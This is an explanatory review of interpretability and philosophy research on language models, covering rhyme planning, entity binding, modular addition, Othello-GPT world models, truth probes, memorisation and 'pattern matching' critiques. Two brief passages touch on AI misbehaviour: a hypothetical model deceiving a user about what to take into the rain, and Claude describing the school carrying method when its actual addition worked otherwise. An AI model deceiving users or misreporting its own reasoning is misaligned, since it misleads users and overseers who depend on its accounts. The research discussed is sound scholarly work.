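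*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes calling this planning only if the model represents a future token at an earlier position and that representation influences the tokens in between. Decoding the rhyme word from a hidden state is not enough. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes between positions where a probe can decode the coming rhyme and positions where replacing the hidden state changes the output to another rhyme.

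Later studies tested more models and got mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) found evidence of planning in all 23 models it tested. For instance, when answering questions, the models chose "a" or "an" in anticipation of the noun that would follow. For rhymes, copying the activity of just two attention heads reproduced most of the effect of inserting a different rhyme.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a rhyming circuit (a part of the network that does a particular task) that needs little planning. About halfway through the second line, features that mark that the line is about to end direct attention back to the end of the first line. This retrieves the required sound, such as "-ayed", and the model ends with a word like "laid". A correct rhyme is therefore poor evidence of planning unless an intervention shows that the model chose the word early.

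### Keeping Alice and Bob apart

Some information can't be stored in a model's parameters because it is new in each prompt. If a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by adding labels, which are themselves vectors:

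- hidden state for "Alice" = vector for Alice + name label 1
- hidden state for "France" = vector for France + country label 1
- hidden state for "Bob" = vector for Bob + name label 2
- hidden state for "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country label 2

To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches Bob's.

If this is right, exchanging the labels on the two countries should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. In a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters, accuracy on the original pairs was 99% for the first person and 100% for the second. It fell to 0% and 3% when the researchers exchanged the country labels, and to 0% and 1% when they exchanged the name labels. When they exchanged both, accuracy returned to 97% and 99% because the labels matched again. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

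Editing the model's position information to reverse the order of the names also changed little. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later found that the binding depends on a part of the hidden state that encodes order of mention. The two results are compatible, because a hidden state could still encode that a name was mentioned second after the researchers changed its position.

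This mechanism doesn't depend on the content being bound, since the same labels work for any names and countries, and labels from one task worked in others. Feng and Steinhardt found it in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, all trained on ordinary text. They also found one question-answering task where models used a different binding mechanism.

An induction head, which continues repeated sequences, is also non-content-specific. When "Michael Jordan" occurs in a text, one attention head marks "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael". If "Michael" occurs again, a head in a later layer finds that mark and raises the logit of "Jordan". Beckmann and Queloz note that the procedure works equally well for random tokens. Researchers first identified it in a two-layer model, and the evidence that large models rely on it is mainly behavioural.

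### Following a variable

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a harder version of binding. They trained a 37.8-million-parameter model only on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" and end with a query for the value of z, which is 8. The answer can be up to four steps from the query, and the other lines are distractions.

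The model's accuracy rose in three phases:

| Phase | What the model had learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the answer is a digit | about 12% |
| 2 | the answer is often the number in the first or second line | 56% |
| 3 | how to follow the chain | over 99.9% |

To see how the final model worked, they changed the 8 to another digit, ran the program again, and copied hidden states from the second run into the first. If copying the state at a given position and layer changed the answer to the new digit, that position held the value at that layer. The value typically moved from the "8" to the "b" in the next line of the chain, then to the "q", and then to the question. A few attention heads moved it, one of them in both the second and third steps. In four-step programs, the trace of the value disappeared partway along the chain, though the model still answered almost all programs correctly.

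This is routing in the technical sense, but here the routing carries out a computation, because the token a head copies from depends on what earlier heads have copied. The procedure also works for different letters and digits, so it is largely independent of the specific content.

The model kept its earlier rule of thumb. When the answer was in the first line, it often sent the number straight to the end, as it had in the second phase, and it used the chain-following mechanism when that shortcut would fail. Wu and colleagues' result shows that a transformer can learn to track variables, but not that models trained on ordinary text do it this way.

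### Addition on a circle

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and 126 − 113 = 13. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so the model could memorise its training sums, and at first it did, with accuracy close to 100% on those sums but low on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums also rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed and apparently sudden generalisation "grokking".

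Beckmann and Queloz explain that the model learned to represent each number as an angle, with 113 making a full circle. The number 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is the same direction as 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. The model never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leaves the direction unchanged.

The model stores the sine and cosine of each angle rather than the angle itself, and combines them using two standard formulas:

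cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For each possible answer with angle C, it then computes a score proportional to cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C matches the sum.

With one circle, 14 scores almost as high as 13, because cosine is nearly flat around its peak. The model therefore also uses circles on which every angle is several times larger. The table shows the scores for 55 + 71 on the basic circle and on one where all angles are 20 times larger:

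| Answer | Basic circle | Angles × 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 19 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

The faster circle separates 13 from 14 but puts 13 very close to 30, which the basic circle rules out. Ruling out 19, the remaining close candidate, takes further circles. The trained model used five circles in total, and the multiple of 20 is only an illustration.

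This circle is part of a known calculation, unlike the circle of months, which word statistics can produce on their own. The calculation is non-content-specific within its domain because the same procedure gives the answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs absent from training. But it works only for addition modulo 113, and it comes from a tiny model that was not trained on sentences.

Nanda and colleagues also showed that grokking is less sudden than it looks. They disabled either the parts that rotate or everything else at different points in training, and found that the rotation mechanism was already forming while accuracy on new sums was still low. Training penalised large parameters, which favours one compact method over thousands of memorised sums. Accuracy jumped once this penalty had removed the memorised answers.

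### Several mechanisms at once

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

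The step for the last digit is content-specific, like an entry in a memorized table, but the model uses the same feature in very different texts. For example, the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 helped to predict "1995" in a citation of an academic journal whose volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

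Beckmann and Queloz argue that such parallel mechanisms are normal in language models. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, while the name promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin and the rules of thumb in Wu and colleagues' model fit the same pattern.

Some philosophers hold that understanding means covering many facts with few principles, and on that view a model's reliance on a collection of partial mechanisms counts against its having understanding. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because their working memory is small, and that a model has no such limit. Their reply explains why a model can manage without simple principles, but it leaves open whether the model will give the right answer in unfamiliar cases, where its mechanisms may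 produce conflicting answers.

Mechanisms within a model can conflict when it evaluates a syllogism. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by G. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025), who found a circuit that correctly processes a syllogism's logical form, whatever its subject. But other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, can overwhelm it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. People make the same kind of mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. So finding a circuit that works regardless of content doesn't by itself show that the circuit determines the model's answer.

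## When a pattern of activity counts as a representation

In machine learning, people often use "representation" for any pattern of activity that varies with some property of the input. By that standard, a puddle represents rain. Philosophers usually want more, because a representation is supposed to help explain what a system does. Millière and Buckner set out three demands that a theory of representation should meet:

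- Information: the state reliably carries information about the thing it represents.
- Use: the system relies on that information, so changing the state changes the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense.
- Error: the state can be wrong.

A puddle carries information about rain, but it does not use that information for anything, and it is not mistaken if the water came from a burst pipe.

### The frog and the bee

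A frog snaps at flies. Suppose a certain brain state triggers the snap, and that flies usually cause this state but bees sometimes do too. We would naturally say that the state represents a fly, and that the frog is mistaken when a bee causes it.

The information condition doesn't support calling either of the frog's snaps a mistake. If a state represents whatever causes it, the frog's state represents "fly or bee" and is correct in both cases. The use condition doesn't help either, because the frog snaps both times and nothing in its behaviour shows that one snap is a mistake.

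Many theories solve this problem by appealing to function, meaning what a state is supposed to do. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts exist today thanks to the pumping earlier hearts did. Similarly, if the frog's brain state persisted because it helped earlier frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies, and a bee sets it off by mistake. This history may not settle whether the state represents flies or food, since catching flies helped those frogs only because flies were food. But on either reading, the state misrepresents a bee that stings the frog instead of feeding it.

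Like evolution, training is a selection process. It strengthens the states in a language model that improve predictions or earn rewards, so a state can acquire a function from what it did during training.

### Testing a verb

Researchers can test these conditions on a simple feature such as grammatical number. In "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb has to agree with "key", although the plural "cabinets" comes right before it.

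Researchers test for information by training a probe to predict from a hidden state whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then checking the probe on new sentences. To find out whether the model uses that information, they change the hidden state and measure the effect on the model's output. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

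They also describe a test for error. Suppose the model wrongly continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are":

1. Apply the probe. If it reads "singular", the mistake arose somewhere else. If it reads "plural", the state may be misrepresenting the subject.
2. Change the state until the probe reads "singular", and leave other information alone.
3. Let the model finish. If it now produces "is", the wrong state caused the wrong verb.

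This test still depends on a theory of function. Without one, a sceptic could say that the state never stood for the subject's grammatical number, only for whatever makes "are" likely, and so was never wrong.

### What a probe score is worth

A probe can also succeed because the text itself gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of a program that sees only simple features of the input, such as short strings of letters. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The probe's share of the gap between them is

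(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 1, a score of 0.9 recovers 80% of the gap if the floor is 0.5, and none of it if the floor is 0.9.

Garg applied this comparison to the probes that Gurnee and Tegmark used to estimate the coordinates of places. Worldwide, letter strings in the names alone accounted for 61% of the variation in location, but the probes recovered well over half of the rest. For places in New York City, letter strings accounted for 33%, while the probes accounted for 22% with a small model and 36% with a large one, so the probes' scores there are not evidence of a map of the city.

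A probe may do little better than a program that only looks at the words of a conversation, even if the model has the representation. For example, probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status were 94–98% accurate, while such a program was 92–98% accurate. The users in these conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the test could not show whether the model represented them.

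### A board that the model never saw

Othello is played with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, but a list of moves doesn't record these changes.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and 512 dimensions, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its training included no statement of the rules and no description of the board.

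On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that started with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the hidden states. Their best nonlinear probes, which were small networks, got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when they used an untrained model. Such a probe can do some computing of its own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the probe, not the model, may have worked out the board. But the same type of probe did much worse on the untrained model's hidden states, which counts against that explanation.

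Linear probes are less open to this objection because they compute so little. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) raised their accuracy from 62–75% to 99% by labelling the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". To see why the labels matter, suppose the model gives a square the value 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then has the value 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no threshold can separate black from white.

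Garg's baseline for this task is a program that records who placed each disc but ignores later colour changes. With the labels "black" and "white", it got 80% of squares right, while the linear probe got 74%. With "mine" and "yours", the program got 81% and the probe 99%, so the model must have kept track of the colour changes.

Both groups also tested whether the model used the pattern. They changed the hidden states to encode different contents for one square, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. An error is either a legal move that the model left out or an illegal one that it included.

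| Change | Average errors before | Average errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: altered board could occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: altered board could never occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible boards are the most convincing case, because the model can't have learned its answers from games that reached them. Nanda and colleagues changed the model's activity simply by adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

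Othello-GPT arguably meets the error condition too. Keeping track of the board improved its predictions during training, which gives the states a function, and after an intervention they are wrong about the actual game. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the disc's true colour, and the change lasted only once they had repeated it at later layers. These errors are artificial, so it would be better still to apply the test for verbs to the model's own illegal moves, by checking whether the probe reads a wrong board when they occur.

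The result has been reported in other networks too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

### World models, weak and strong

Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has a "world model". It has one in the weak sense that Millière and Buckner define, which is a representation whose structure matches that of some part of the world and which the system relies on to succeed. The definition requires reliance because matching structures are easy to find. For example, one could pair 64 books on a shelf with the squares of an Othello board, but nothing would be using that pairing to play the game.

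A stronger sense requires the representation to respect the rules everywhere. According to Millière and Buckner, later research suggests that Othello-GPT doesn't meet this standard. It seems to have learned many local rules, which sometimes conflict, and to combine their results. A made-up example is "if the opponent has just played C4 and D4 was mine, D4 is now theirs". This is right only if another of the opponent's discs closes the line on the far side, so other rules would have to correct it otherwise.

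The model's steps also don't always follow a clear order. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the model first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. They suggest that it has a shortcut for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Interventions late in the game left an average of only 0.11 errors, so the model still uses the board then.

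I'm inclined to see local rules as a flaw in the model's method more than in its representation, since a patchwork of rules can still produce a board that is 99% accurate.

Another strong sense requires a system to use its world model to plan, by simulating the results of possible moves. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. But it was trained on random games, and whether a move is legal depends only on the current board, so looking ahead would not have improved its predictions.

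### From cooling a drink with ice to cooling it with yesterday

Othello has a handful of exact rules, while the everyday world has far more and nobody can list them. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for signs that language models encode some of them. They used sentences of four kinds:

- Commonplace: someone cooled a drink with ice.
- Improbable: someone cooled it with snow.
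- Impossible: someone cooled it with fire.
- Nonsensical: someone cooled it with yesterday.

Comparing the probabilities a model gives to the sentences is an unreliable method. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found that models did worse than chance under some conditions. The models gave "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than a sentence that was unlikely but possible, presumably because brakes have more to do with cars.

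Lepori and colleagues worked with hidden states instead. They paired sentences from two categories, subtracted one sentence's hidden state at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences to get one vector for each pair of categories. To classify two new sentences, they checked which sentence's hidden state had the larger dot product with the vector.

In models with at least two billion parameters, this matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories that could be tested. It also worked on sentences designed to mislead, such as "the laptop bought the teacher", which has the same words as "the teacher bought the laptop", and "the research was funded by the microscope", which keeps to one topic but makes no sense. Improbable and impossible events were the hardest to tell apart, and Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*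 (2026) reports about 85% accuracy for such close categories.

The vectors also reflected disagreement between people. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicted, from a sentence's dot products with three of the vectors, what share of people would call the event possible. They fitted another that used only sentence probability. These are results for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

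| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The statistical model, which learned from people's answers to other sentences, assigned about 50% to events that divided people equally. It based these predictions on the positions the language model supplied. Brown University's account attributes the percentages to the language models themselves.

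So the information condition is well supported, but there is little evidence for use, and Lepori and colleagues call it preliminary. They added the vectors to the hidden states of two small models while the models completed 30 sentences. Gemma normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". With the vector for impossible events, it produced "new song" and "snake", and with the one for nonsense, "smile". The continuations became less probable in the expected order, but many were just odd. The experiment compared them only with completions produced without intervention, so it can't rule out that any vector of that size would have made the text stranger.

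It is also unclear exactly what the vectors represent. The vector that separates impossible from nonsensical events tracked how easily people could picture what a sentence described, which is related to whether the event makes sense but isn't the same thing.

### Conditions for a belief

A model could represent impossible events without taking any particular statement to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal state would have to be like to count as a belief. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

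| Condition | What it requires | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | mostly right where the model should know the answer | true beliefs should help to explain the model's success |
| Coherence | consistent across negation, "and", "or" and rewording | otherwise there is no saying what the model believes |
| Uniformity | the same method reads it for cities, numbers and other subjects | researchers can then read beliefs on new subjects |
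| Use | the model relies on it to produce its output | beliefs guide action |

Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a pattern represents truth, because other properties correlate with truth in any practical set of test statements. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also easy to verify online and widely believed.

Herrmann and Levinstein had found an example of this in earlier work. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60%. Millière and Buckner report that such probes did worse than chance on the negated statements.

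This is what we should expect if the probes respond to something like whether a statement sounds like an ordinary fact. Suppose a probe classifies 80% of plain statements correctly and ignores the word "not". It gives each negated statement the same answer as the plain version, but negation reverses the correct answer, so it classifies only 20% of the negated statements correctly. On an equal mixture of the two, it scores 50%.

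Coherence alone is not enough to show that a direction represents truth either. Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that looks for a direction with consistent answers, without labels for truth. But a direction that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as consistent as one that tracks truth, and the method also failed when Herrmann and Levinstein reworded statements using negation.

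It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses its representation of a square on a board, because what people do with a belief depends on what they want. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If researchers pushed its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model uses that state. But a model trying to deceive the user might recommend the apple, and it would need true beliefs to do so.

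### Truth probes since then

Later evidence is more favourable to truth probes. Lee and colleagues list two studies from 2025 that found linear directions for truthfulness in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a direction for truth that carried over from one subject to another, and Garg later rechecked their probes.

Some of the probes' scores turned out to mean little, because a program that saw only strings of letters and words was right 97–99% of the time on statements about which of two numbers is larger. But when Garg trained on those statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, the program was right 49% of the time and the probes 97%. When the training used plain and negated statements about cities and the test used negated translations, the program scored 50% and the probes 96–99%.

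Probes can handle negation, at least when their training includes it. This supports accuracy and part of coherence and uniformity. However, Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction for truth could differ between plain and negated statements about the same cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. Garg's comparison concerns only information, so it can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Marks and Tegmark did intervene, moving a statement's hidden state towards "true" or "false" and checking how the model then labelled the statement. Labelling is a narrow use compared with giving advice about the rain.

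Not everyone thinks that belief requires a state of this type. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) that we can attribute beliefs to models from what they say and do, as we do with people. Cappelen and Dever argue that if a model answers a question, it must have the beliefs that make answering a coherent act. Others object that models' answers vary too much with the wording of the prompt for the models to have stable beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, but they think that behaviour is weaker evidence of belief in a language model than in a person, and that a model's internal states are much easier to inspect.

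The frog's problem also arises for language models. Suppose a model's state marks a popular misconception as true. The state is wrong if it represents truth, but right if it represents what people commonly write. Pretraining favours the second reading because it rewards predicting what people write. But post-training can reward factual accuracy, and Millière and Buckner cite an argument that this could give a state the function of tracking facts about the world. As with calibration, the useful test cases are statements that most texts get wrong, provided that the training data also includes evidence against the common view.

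## What "mere pattern matching" could mean, and the tests of it

A sceptic can accept that a model represents an Othello board, or even whether a statement is true, and still say that it only matches patterns. People use "pattern matching" to mean at least four different processes, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

Suppose the word "blen" appears nowhere in a model's training text, and the prompt is "A blen is a whale. Is a blen a mammal?"

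| Version of the charge | How the model would answer | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | finds a stored copy of the prompt and repeats what followed it | right answers to prompts that match no stored text |
| Word-sequence counts | continues the last few words as they most often continued in training | right answers that depend on earlier words |
| Interpolation | combines the answers to similar questions, such as one about narwhals | reliable success on cases unlike any in training |
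| Abstract patterns | fills in a template: X is a Y, all Ys are Z, so X is Z | failure when only the words in the template change |

Lookup fails here because no copy is stored. A program that counts five-word sequences might answer "yes" by luck, but it would have to give the same answer if "whale" became "shark", because the last five words would not change. Interpolation and templates could both handle the change, so we need harder tests to tell them apart.

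### Looking up stored answers

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that holds conversations entirely by lookup. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. The machine, which philosophers later named Blockhead, would pass an hour-long test of conversation, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

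Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but we learn nothing about the player from them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disagrees and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence.

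The list would be impossibly long. Block uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. He replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. Logical possibility is enough for a point about the concept of intelligence, but it doesn't support the claim that real language models work this way.

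Real models have limited storage, which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no regularities, so a model can beat chance only by memorising them. Recording a token to which a model gives probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. Without a trained model, a token drawn at random from 2,048 options takes 11 bits to record. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, recording it takes only 1 bit, so the model has stored the other 10. The total stored across all the strings levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

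At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. This is a rough estimate because the rate comes from much smaller models, but text can't be compressed by anything like a factor of 2,000. When the researchers trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised passages until their capacity was full. With more text than that, the models stored less about individual passages and more about general patterns.

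Models do memorise some passages, but it is easy to overcount them because, as Morris and colleagues point out, a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for short prompts that got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The search also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

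One test of memorisation compares training text with similar text that the model never saw. Researchers gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training. The model continued 7.54% of the training passages correctly for 10 tokens, but the false-positive rate, estimated from the newer passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

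Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised large parts of some popular books. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave any passage in a newer book by the same author, excluding quotations from older works. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

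These probabilities can be tiny. If each of a passage's 50 tokens had a probability of 30%, the whole passage would have a probability of less than 10⁻²⁶. The cut-offs for the books lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would probably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

So lookup is a fair description of some outputs, but it can't explain all of them, because models have too little storage and, as Millière and Buckner note, they produce text that their training data doesn't contain.

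### Word counts and stochastic parrots

Before neural networks, language models typically counted how often each word followed each short sequence of words. The number of possible sequences limits this method. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences of five tokens, and a training text of 15 trillion tokens can contain at most 1.5 × 10¹³ of them. When a sequence isn't in the training text, the program has to fall back on a shorter one.

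*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tests how much of a transformer's output n-gram counts can reproduce. The rules it uses can skip some of the preceding tokens. The best-fitting rule's top prediction matched the model's at 79% of positions in a set of simple children's stories and 68% in Wikipedia.

This is good evidence that much of prediction is routine, but the comparison favours the rules because it uses the model's own prediction to pick the rule for each position. Agreement also falls quickly over a whole sentence. If each of 20 tokens independently had a 79% chance of matching, all 20 would match less than 1% of the time. The experiments on binding also count against this version of the charge, because swapping two labels inside a model changed its answer even though the prompt stayed the same.

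The best-known version of the charge comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. This sounds like word counting, but they acknowledge that transformers use far more context than the older models did. Their argument is about communication:

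1. Languages pair forms with meanings, but the training data contains only forms.
2. People who communicate have intentions and keep track of what the other person believes. The training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.
3. The model's text therefore has no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader behind it.
4. It seems coherent because readers automatically interpret fluent text as if someone meant something by it.

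"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns about practical consequences, including that nobody is accountable for what the text a language model produces says. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

The fourth step is plausible, since people do read intentions into text. The third step combines claims that need different evidence. "No model of the world" is too strong if it covers the weak sense of a world model, because Othello-GPT learned to track a board from lists of moves alone. Othello is a toy world, but an argument that relies only on the training data should apply there too. No test score can refute the claim about intent in the same way. The first step raises the question of whether form is enough for meaning, which Bender had discussed a year earlier in a thought experiment about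 an octopus.

### From the training objective to the ability

A shorter argument reaches a similar conclusion by claiming that a model trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens. This is the redescription fallacy, which Millière and Buckner criticise for ignoring post-training and mistaking the training objective for a full description of the system. Their earlier *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines the fallacy more broadly, as denying that a system has a capacity because the system can be described less abstractly. By the same reasoning, a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The argument would be valid only with evidence that a system fitting the less abstract description can't have the capacity.

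A training objective can reward several methods. Training on text that contains "55 + 71 = 126" rewards a model for producing "126", whether it memorised the sum or calculated it. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 first memorised sums and then calculated them, while its objective stayed the same.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly explains the mistake using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: what problem a system solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. "Pattern matching" describes the problem a model is trained to solve, but almost nothing about the procedure it learns. Kelly compares it to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the river's course.

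A sceptic can give up the word "only" and still have a good argument, because the training objective may explain where a model fails even if it doesn't limit what the model can learn. Kelly accepts that the objective explains many of models' failures on rare tasks, and their tendency to produce likely continuations rather than accurate ones.

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Embers of Autoregression* by asking GPT-4 to decode text in which each letter was shifted a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13, for example, turns "whale" into "junyr". The procedure is the same for any text, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. In a follow-up, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did considerably better but was still more accurate when the answer was likely.

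This supports the sceptic's weaker claim, because the cipher is no harder to decode when the sentence is unlikely. It doesn't support the stronger claim, because GPT-4 couldn't have got 13% of the unlikely sentences right by guessing. It must have been doing some decoding, though unreliably.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation means handling a new case that lies among the training cases, and extrapolation means handling one outside their range. Suppose a program is given the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and joins the points with straight lines. For 5.5 it gives 30.5, close to the true 30.25. For 20 it extends the last line and gives 290, when the answer is 400. A program that had learned to multiply each number by itself would get both right.

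Questions in language don't lie along a number line, so it is often unclear whether one falls inside or outside the training cases. A syllogism about "blens", a made-up word, is close in form to thousands of training examples even though its wording is unlike anything in the training text. The claim that a model "only interpolates" therefore has no definite meaning until the sceptic specifies how to measure similarity, just as nearness between vectors depends on the measure used.

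Researchers get around this by controlling the training data. In the SCAN dataset, a network learns to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions (JUMP JUMP), and is then tested on new combinations or longer sequences. Early networks did poorly, but many transformers later reached good or perfect scores on SCAN and similar datasets, some with changes to the model or the data.

Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are nearly perfect at using familiar words in new places within familiar structures, but at first failed almost completely on new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Researchers later traced part of this failure to accidental features of how the answers were written in the datasets. When they removed these features from the training data, the same kind of model did significantly better.

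Models trained only on text in which subjects stand right next to their verbs still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated the two. The researchers knew the models had not seen such sentences in training, so the models must have extrapolated, at least in this respect.

### Altered versions of familiar puzzles

Commercial models train on too much text for this kind of control, so researchers change a familiar problem slightly and check whether the model's answer reflects the change. Bender and colleagues relied on such evidence. In 2019, for example, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT scored up to 77% on a test of understanding arguments, three points below untrained people. It had learned that words such as "not" tended to indicate the right answer. When they balanced the test to make these cues useless, BERT did no better than chance.

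*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Across the whole set, accuracy fell by up to about 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models tested.

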